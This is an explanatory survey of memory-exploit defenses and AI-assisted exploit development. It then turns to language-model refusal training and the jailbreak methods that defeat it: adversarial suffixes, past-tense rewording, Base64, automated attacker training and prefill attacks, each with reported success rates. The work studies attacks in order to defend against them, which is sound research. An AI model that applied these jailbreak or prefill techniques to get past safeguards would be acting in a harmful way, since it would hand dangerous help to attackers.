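Returns are easier to check, because a function should always go back to the place that called it. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of each return address in a separate part of memory, and the program compares the two before returning. This catches an attacker who skips over the canary and changes the return address directly, and there is no secret value to leak. The defense works only if the attacker can't change the second copy. Szekeres and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 6.5% for one version.

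In 2018, 13 years after the CFI proposal, Apple added a related protection, pointer authentication codes, to its A12 chip. The processor attaches a signature to a pointer and checks it before use. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025), this protects the flow of execution even after an attacker has corrupted memory. The protection also depends on a secret, and Apple acknowledges that timing differences in the original version could have let an attacker find a valid signature.

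None of these checks stops a data-only attack, in which the program follows a permitted path using false data. In Bellovin's example from early Unix, an attacker overwrites a login flag, and every jump and return that follows is legitimate.

### What developers would pay for

Szekeres and colleagues found that protections with more than about 10% overhead rarely became widespread. Some people in the industry set the limit at 5%. A protection also had to work with existing source code and old libraries, and not crash healthy programs. These conditions ruled out most of the stronger proposals.

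| Technique | What it does | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow stack | Checks return addresses against a second copy | under 6.5% |
| Data space randomization | Encrypts variables in memory | 15% |
| SoftBound | Checks the bounds of every pointer when the program uses it | 67% |
| CRED | Checks the bounds of character arrays only | about 100% |

The figures come from different benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little. SoftBound has been proven to detect every out-of-bounds access if it protects every part of the program, but its overhead was well above what developers accepted.

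In 2013 the researchers considered adding processor features unrealistic and looked only at software. Memory tagging, the next major protection, later became practical because chip makers added hardware for it.

### Memory tagging

*Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) explains the version of memory tagging designed by Arm, whose processor designs most phones use. It gives every 16-byte block of memory a 4-bit tag and stores a matching tag in unused bits of each pointer to that block. The processor compares the two tags before every read or write. The access fails if the pointer has run into a neighboring buffer with a different tag, or if the program uses an old pointer to memory that has since received a new tag.

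A four-bit tag has only 16 possible values. If the new tag is random, an attacker with an old pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of a match, which is far better than the odds of guessing a canary. But an exploit that needs three such matches succeeds only 1 time in 4,096, and a failed attempt can crash the program. If the system always gives adjacent buffers different tags, an overflow into the next buffer fails every time. Storing the tags takes about 3% of the memory they cover.

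Arm published its memory-tagging design in 2019. Apple found it unsuitable as a live defense, partly because the processor didn't check access to untagged memory such as global variables. The two companies worked on a revised version, which Arm released in 2022. Google offered the original to at-risk Android users who opted in. StickyTags and TikTag then showed that attackers could learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones from the way the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

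Apple made the revised version an always-on default in September 2025, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, six years after Arm's first specification. Apple calls the whole system Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). It covers the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 processes.

MIE also includes memory allocators that keep different types of data apart in software, and it uses tags for the smaller allocations that software can't separate. Several other measures keep the tags secret, such as frequently reseeding the random generator that chooses them. Apple reports minimal impact on performance but says it devoted an extraordinary amount of chip area, processor speed and memory to security.

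Apple's own attack team tested the system from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones, replacing bugs that no longer worked, and tried recent bugs that seemed most likely to survive. It could not restore any of the old chains. This test was harder than StackGuard's in 1998 because the attackers knew the defense and adapted to it. But they worked for Apple, which published few details of the results. Apple acknowledges that some bugs survive, such as an overflow within a single allocation, but calls them extremely rare.

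Outside researchers bypassed MIE eight months after its release. On May 14, 2026, the security company Calif announced an exploit that went from an ordinary user account to full administrator rights on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip (9to5Mac, 2026). Calif had found the bugs on April 25 and built a working exploit by May 1. It called this the first public macOS kernel exploit on hardware with MIE.

The attack was data-only, so it didn't need to redirect the program's jumps. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) later revealed that the attack combined two bugs, one of which leaked kernel memory. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6. The attacker had to be running programs on the Mac already, whereas Apple mainly wanted to stop remote iPhone spyware. Still, the attack shows that a leak and a second flaw could defeat protections that took Apple five years to build.

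### Removing the flaw

The protections so far leave the bug in the program and make it harder to exploit. Memory-safe languages are designed to prevent the bug itself. Rust, for example, checks array accesses and rejects most code that could use a pointer after the memory it points to has been freed. Programmers can bypass some of these rules in blocks marked "unsafe," which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

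In 2019, Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new Android code without rewriting all the old code. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%, according to a short news summary in The Tech Tribune, *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

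The counts show a real decline, whereas the share alone could have fallen because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. Rust can't explain all of the decline, because Google's developers added very little Rust to Android before 2023. The earlier part was probably due more to other changes, such as the use of Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe.

Vander Stoep also compares the rates of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust and in C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One case is a small sample, but even if the expected number were five or six, the rate would be only about 1 per million. The bigger uncertainty is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. Rust's advantage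 could shrink as its code ages, but it would have to shrink enormously to disappear.

The switch to Rust also seems to have saved Google's developers time. Rust changes were in code review for about 25% less time than C++ changes of similar size, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The Rust and C++ tasks may not have been equally difficult, but many of the same developers worked in both languages.

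The one Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator had already made it unexploitable by placing inaccessible pages around the buffer, so the overflow caused a crash. Google therefore keeps the older protections, especially for the remaining C and C++ code.

Added layers of protection made exploits harder to build, but Szekeres and colleagues could still point to attacks that defeated every protection in common use in 2013. By contrast, Android's move to memory-safe code coincided with a large drop in flaws.

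### When AI does the attacker's work

Many of these protections are useful because getting around them takes skill and time. AI systems can now do part of that work. Calif used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find the bugs for its MIE exploit and to help develop the exploit. The model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but Calif says human experts were important for getting past MIE.

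*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on two new benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. For each one, the model received a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the bug, and had to write an exploit. It ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model tested with the same setup did so in any. The graders repeated exploits with different random memory layouts, so the model couldn't succeed by copying an address from an earlier run.

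ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended within two hours each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. These tests ran with protections such as kernel ASLR switched off, so they show skill at writing exploits but provide little evidence of how well those protections work. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both supplied a known flaw, so the model didn't have to find one. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, although ExploitBench's makers checked the results on their benchmark.

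In a less formal test, an AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 tried to exploit one of Calif's two bugs. In an account published by Suiche (2026) in *Calif MIE, Part I*, the agent reported that after five days it could write to kernel memory but had not gained administrator rights. This is weak evidence because the agent was reporting on its own work.

AI can make it easier to find a leak and combine it with other bugs, but it doesn't improve the odds of guessing a random secret, such as a canary that changes after every crash. Attackers have used leaks to defeat canaries, ASLR and, in Calif's attack, a system built on memory tagging, so easier bug-finding probably weakens all of these protections.

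Removing flaws makes this kind of attack harder in a way that AI can't easily reverse. If an attack needs one leak and one bug that allows writing, a program with 10 of each gives the attacker 100 possible pairs. If developers remove half of each, only 25 pairs remain. Vander Stoep similarly argues that having fewer vulnerabilities makes the other protections more effective, because attackers have fewer bugs to chain together.

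Defenders can also make AI systems waste effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied 300 runs in which an AI agent searched for bugs. The agent took 11.1 times as long to check a suspected bug as to propose it. They therefore added decoy code to programs, which looked vulnerable but sat behind a condition that no input could meet. The condition used a hard mathematical problem, so the defender could prove the code was unreachable but an attacker would struggle to.

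With the same budget, five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities in programs with decoys than in programs without them. An agent warned that there might be decoys still found 37.2% fewer than an agent given the same warning when there were none. The decoys slowed the programs by less than 1%. But they didn't remove any bugs, and an attacker with a larger budget could check more of the code.

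## Refusal training and jailbreak prompts

### How developers train refusals

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning, the same method that teaches a model to follow instructions. Developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and adjust the model's weights to make those refusals more probable.

Preference training instead has the model write several answers to one request, and human raters or another model judge which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, then adjust the chat model toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Refusals become more likely when raters prefer them to harmful answers, and less likely when raters prefer helpful answers to needless refusals.

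Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, can also learn to consult written rules. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that OpenAI trained the reasoning of its first such models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on its usage policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning helps the company's models follow OpenAI's guidelines and resist attempts to get around them. Developers can combine any of these methods with adversarial training, which adds jailbreaks to the training data.

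Developers could instead filter dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data, but they would have to check billions or trillions of examples and train the model again from the beginning. They might also remove facts that doctors or security engineers need. Andriushchenko and Flammarion taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse a family of reworded requests with 394 example refusals and about 7,500 ordinary conversations. Safety training for a leading model takes far more work, but it doesn't require repeating the pre-training.

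### Refusal rates on direct requests

When people ask directly for something harmful, recent models nearly always decline. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, on 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false voting information. The model responded safely to all 300, and it refused only one of 300 legitimate requests. If the harmful requests are a fair sample, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%.

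Anthropic also runs a broader test of direct requests covering its usage policy. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of the harmful requests, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* called the test saturated, meaning that scores had almost no room left to improve.

The rate hasn't risen steadily since then. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, gives about 99.2% for Opus 4.6 and 97.84% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed some of the test's categories between system cards, so a gap of a percentage point or two may be weak evidence of a difference between the models. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, gave undesirable responses to direct harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

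Models refuse less reliably when they work as agents that write and run code or operate a computer. Anthropic tested its models on 61 cyber-related requests that violate its policy, running each 10 times, and on 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. The models ran without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
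|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 improved on Haiku 4.5 while also helping with more of the permitted security requests (98.9%, up from 88.7%). However, every model in the table failed to refuse at least a ninth of harmful requests.

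### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Jailbreaks for ChatGPT began to spread on social media as soon as OpenAI released it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work.

They called the first one "competing objectives." A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In the paper's mild example, GPT-4 refuses to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but it answers when the user also tells it to begin with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The model has been trained to follow harmless instructions like this one, and once it has written the sentence, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation in the kind of text it learned from.

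To check this explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable sentence with a plain greeting. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful prompts with the agreeable sentence and 6% with the greeting. The result fits the explanation, but the difference is only five prompts, and Claude v1.3 refused all 32 either way. Similarly, in a second check, GPT-4 answered 25% of the prompts when the user banned the usual wording of refusals and none when the user reversed those rules.

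The second cause is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training never covered. For example, a user could ask the stop-sign question in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 learned to read Base64 during pre-training, but its safety training probably included few or no such requests. When Wei and colleagues encoded their prompts and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the question, so the more capable model was easier to attack this way.

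Combining simple attacks worked much better. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 prompts against GPT-4 and 81% against Claude v1.3. For each prompt, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The researchers then tried their three best attacks on 317 new prompts, and at least one succeeded on 96% of them against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude. They graded the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

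Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. They say OpenAI based GPT-4 on InstructGPT, whose training objective rewards preferred answers but also penalizes the model for drifting from the base model's probabilities and for getting worse at predicting pre-training text. Safety therefore competes with other goals even during safety training. Each new code or language that a larger model learns is also one more thing safety training has to cover.

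Evidence for the two causes is indirect because outsiders couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models. The strongest jailbreaks also exploit both causes at once, so their success doesn't show which one was responsible. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says researchers don't understand the failures well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model can block individually.

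### Optimized suffixes

People had to devise the first jailbreaks themselves. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for one that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The suffix is a short string of tokens that doesn't have to mean anything.

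For each request xⱼ in a training set, the researchers wrote an opening tⱼ that agrees to help and restates the request. The program then looks for the one suffix s that maximizes

Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | xⱼ, s),

where P is the probability that the model begins its answer with that opening. Because of the logarithm, a suffix scores badly if the opening stays very improbable for even a few requests.

Zou and colleagues optimized the suffix only to make the model open its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. The opening includes the restatement because a suffix could otherwise get an agreeable first word by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. They expected that a model that began this way would go on to provide the harmful content, and it usually did. This was an early sign of shallow safety alignment, the later finding that safety training changes a model's output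 probabilities mainly over the first few tokens.

The search needs the model's weights to estimate which changes to the suffix would help. It tests a sample of those changes, keeps the best and repeats. After a search on 25 requests, a single suffix worked on 98 of 100 new requests to the open-weight model Vicuna. Another worked on 84 of 100 new requests to a Llama 2 model.

Suffixes found using open-weight models also worked on hosted models whose weights the researchers didn't have. The next table covers 388 requests, each counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

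| Hosted model | Direct request | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |

The paper's text also gives 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining the difference. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the suffixes transferred so well to GPT-3.5. Longer searches sometimes made transfer worse, because the suffix became too specific to the models used in the search.

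Zou and colleagues also tried rewording the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused. One of the researchers had 30 seconds to rephrase each request by hand while keeping the suffix, and got answers to nearly all of them. Someone who already had a working suffix needed very little of the technical skill required to find one.

By 2024, this type of attack had mostly stopped working on OpenAI's newer models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a published set of suffixes that other researchers had optimized on Vicuna. The suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o.

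### Rewording in the past tense

The same study found a much simpler attack that did work on GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of 100 harmful requests into a question about the past. For example, "How do I pick a lock?" would become "How did people pick locks?" They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if at least one answer was harmful. They judged the answers with two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, and a simple rule-based check.

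| Target model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

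A single rewording succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. If every request had had that chance on every try, 20 tries would have succeeded on virtually all of them. The actual figure was 88%, so some requests were much harder than others. Across the models, the attack succeeded least often on requests involving harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain more words that reveal they are harmful. They also suggest that models may treat questions about history as harmless, or that the training data contained more harmful requests about the future, but they didn't test either idea.

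R2D2's result is the most damaging for refusal training. Its developers trained it specifically to resist the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues, but the past-tense attack still succeeded on 98% of requests.

The researchers then tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired with refusals. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate on the other 50 requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of harmless but borderline requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, it refused 6% of those harmless requests, and the attack still succeeded 24% of the time.

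### Tests of unfiltered models in 2026

Hosted products now add filters around the model, which can hide how the model itself would respond. OpenAI therefore turns its filters off for the jailbreak tests in its system card. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

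An attacker can try more than once. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 tries would succeed about 83% of the time. Against Sol, with a 41% chance per try, the attacker would need only three or four tries to do as well. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so OpenAI also tests with attackers that hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

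Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In general, one language model writes prompts, the target model answers them, a judge scores the answers, and training adjusts the first model toward prompts that score well. This is difficult when the target is well trained, because it refuses almost everything at first and the attacking model has no successes to learn from.

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) first trained the attacking model against easier versions of the target. They tested two open-weight models without filters, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. For each model, they chose four requests about illegal drugs, explosives or chemical weapons on which thousands of prompts from a less trained attacker had all failed.

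After training on one request at a time, the attacking model succeeded on 26% to 61% of single tries against gpt-oss-120b, depending on the request. Against Gemma without reasoning, it succeeded on under 1% to 50%, and some training runs found no successful attack. A language model judged the answers and counted only those that were specific and technically credible, but it could have been wrong about the chemistry.

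Burzyński and colleagues also found that a trained attacking model could get answers to requests it had never practiced on, often on the first try. They trained attacking models on eight requests together and tested them on 39 others. Against Gemma, their method succeeded on 44% of single tries and a rival method on 60%. Against gpt-oss-120b, even ordinary training without easier targets reached 56%.

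This took more expertise than rewording a question. The researchers needed computing power and knowledge of how to train models. For the two specialized methods, they also needed the target's weights to build easier versions of it, and someone attacking a hosted model wouldn't have those. But a person given a working prompt needs none of this, just as ChatGPT users could copy jailbreaks from social media in 2023. None of these tests measured how long a skilled person would need to break a leading model by hand.

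### Reasoning models and earlier models

Reasoning made o1-preview only slightly more resistant to past-tense questions than GPT-4o, with attack success rates of 78% for o1-preview and 88% for GPT-4o by the GPT-4 judge. The difference in the models' own refusals may be smaller, because OpenAI's input filter for o1 blocked about 27% of past-tense requests. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the o1 models' harmful answers were often less specific and less useful to an attacker. The reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the models answered anyway because the question was about history.

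Burzyński and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they attacked Gemma with its reasoning switched on and off. Their method's average success rate over the four requests was about 13% with reasoning and about 16% without it. With reasoning on, success rose on two requests and fell on the other two, so the results don't show a clear benefit from reasoning. On direct requests, where there is less room to improve, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 99.06% of the time with extended thinking and 98.45% without it.

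Astra refuses many more cyber jailbreaks than Sol. Both models write a chain of thought, so that alone can't explain the difference. Training against attacks is a more likely explanation, and OpenAI attributes most of the difference to it.

### Whether patches generalize

Critics of refusal training sometimes say that each patch only blocks a known phrasing, and the early evidence mostly supports them. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of prompts with GPT-4 but never on Claude. However, Claude also refused a harmless question asked in the same role-play, and other attacks still worked on it. GPT-4o resisted older attacks that added adversarial suffixes to prompts, but it was vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased in the past tense.

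Even in 2024, though, patches did more than block exact phrasings. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests on topics that weren't in its training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also note that refusal training tends to carry over from one language to another. It did not always carry over to different styles of asking.

OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that models have also become better at refusing unfamiliar jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. The attackers in the conversation tests were also new to Astra, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those it used in training. A model that had only memorized old phrasings would probably do much worse.

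The comparison with older models is less convincing. OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to break earlier GPT models, so the fixed prompts target those models' weaknesses. Another model could score better on them just by having different weaknesses. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* makes this objection, saying that Astra gets to "move last." Using a new attacker to write half the prompts shows that Astra hasn't merely memorized its training data, but it doesn't remove Astra's advantage over Sol.

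Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, raise the same problem. On coding tasks, an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. This is a large improvement, but an attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 might succeed more often.

OpenAI's conversation tests are better evidence because the attackers respond to the model they are attacking. Astra's results on those tests improved, but according to the commentary, its worst-case results are far from 100% and a determined attacker will succeed in jailbreaking it. OpenAI's actual plan, also according to the commentary, is to catch such an attacker by monitoring outside the model.

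## Prefilled answers and safety training limited to the first words

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that would make a model begin its answer by agreeing to help. Anyone who controls the software around the model can skip the search and write the beginning of the answer themselves. This is called prefilling, and it also has harmless uses. For example, a developer may supply the first few characters of an answer to get it in a format that other software can read.

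### How prefilling works

Let x be the request and ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ the k tokens that the attacker has chosen. The software puts these tokens in place of the first k it would have drawn, and draws the next one from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) gives this definition. The attacker changes neither the request nor the weights. A prefill works because the model continues from the opening of its answer, even if the attacker wrote that opening.

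Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, but finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time once it has started. Without a prefill, the chance of a complete harmful answer is 0.001 × 0.9, or about 1 in 1,100. A prefill supplies the compliant opening, so the chance rises to 90%. The model starts writing after the point where it would have refused, much as the overflow in the yaSSL attack started writing beyond the canary.

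### Shallow safety alignment

Real models turned out to resemble this example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety alignment shallow when it mainly affects the first few tokens of the answer. The paper compares small Llama 2 and Gemma base models with the chat models built from them.

The chat models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 began with one of two phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. In the base models, which had no safety training, prefilling the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When only "I apologize" was prefilled, the share was about 14% for both.

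The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who refuse a request don't usually go on to help with it. Safety training could therefore achieve good refusal rates just by teaching the models to start with a refusal.

To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They gave the base model and the chat model the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then compared their predictions for token k. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

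Dₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v) × log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)],

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary and both probabilities depend on the instruction and the answer so far. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to help. If the chat model gives the refusing token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities a few tokens later are 12% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.002.

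For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did. The measure covers all differences between the models, including style and punctuation, so a low value doesn't prove that an answer will be harmful. But prefilling did lead to harmful answers, as the low divergence suggests. GPT-4 judged none of Llama 2's answers to the plain instructions harmful, but it judged 42.1% harmful when the researchers prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when they prefilled 40.

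Shallow alignment also helps explain why optimized suffixes and repeated sampling work, since both can produce a compliant opening.

### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods do little to extend a model's safety past its first few words. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than beginning a harmful answer and then stopping. Reinforcement learning scores only answers the model has written itself, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

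Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, instead attribute this to uneven training signals across an answer. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which indicate how much each weight contributed to a prediction error. They argue that gradients from later tokens are weaker because those tokens depend on a longer context, while early tokens influence everything after them. Safety training would then thoroughly change how the model begins an answer, but its effect on the rest would be incomplete.

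To find the unfinished parts, they looked for tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. These were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, with few openly harmful terms. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

They then ran both models side by side and lowered the scores of these tokens at every step of the answer. If s_base(v) and s_chat(v) are the scores the models give a token before converting them to probabilities, the penalty is

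α × [s_base(v) − s_chat(v)],

where α sets its strength. With four-token prefills, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most tests of general ability changed by no more than a point or two. Because running a second model is expensive, the researchers also developed a training method based on the same idea, and they report that it cut attack success by 48% to 98%.

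These results are good evidence that moving a model further from its base version can restore refusals. They support the explanation less strongly, because the penalty should work whether faint gradients or missing examples caused the gap. The best way to tell these causes apart is to add the missing examples without changing the training method.

### Training on recovery examples

Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training text starts with the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, then breaks off, often in mid-sentence, and continues with the refusal. Training raises the probability of the refusal by minimizing

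0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E means the average over the examples. The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the original model's own answers y′, so that the model stays useful. In half of the recovery examples k is zero, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100.

The researchers applied this to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using 256 harmful examples.

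| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

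General helpfulness fell only slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. The divergence from the base model also rose over the later tokens, as intended.

This favors their explanation over the one from Bach and colleagues. The model learned to refuse deep into an answer with the same token-by-token training objective, once the data included examples of doing so. Weaker gradients may still slow this learning, but they didn't prevent it.

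In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on four models. They gave each model either more ordinary refusal training or training that included recovery examples. The table gives the success rates of prefilling attacks.

| Model | Original | More refusal training | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
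| Mistral 7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

More of the usual refusal training barely helped, and it made Llama 2 more than twice as vulnerable. The recovery examples worked on every model.

They did much less against some other attacks. An attacker with the weights can suppress the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that accounts for much of its tendency to refuse. This attack still succeeded 77% to 81% of the time on the three models for which Xie and colleagues report it. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded 92.5% of the time on Mistral, slightly more often than on the original model. Xie and colleagues' own method, DeepRefusal, randomly suppresses the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. This cut the success rate of the refusal-direction attack to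 0.2% on Llama 3 and zero on Gemma, but only to 36.9% on Llama 2.

The low figures for prefilling also call for some caution, because the prefills Qi and colleagues tested were the opening tokens of ready-made harmful answers, much like those in the training examples. An adaptive attacker would try openings that look different.

### What the model recognizes

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that prefilled models had detected the harm in requests they went on to answer. Kwon, an independent researcher, trained a simple classifier to read harmfulness from a model's internal activations at the end of the request. Those activations come before the answer, so a prefill can't alter them.

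In four small models, a short compliant prefill cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 63–100% to 0–5%. The classifier still gave the requests that the models answered average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as those they had refused without a prefill. The prefill was somewhat less effective on larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% on a model with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% on one with 14 billion.

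Kwon then tried to restore refusals in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, by strengthening its internal signal for harm over different parts of the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening the signal over this whole stretch brought refusals back to 41%. Strengthening it over only the first half, which was the prefill and about seven more tokens, gave 42%, while the second half gave only 6%, even at double strength. The first token alone gave 9%. The decision whether to refuse therefore seems to take more than one token but not many, which broadly agrees with Qi and colleagues.

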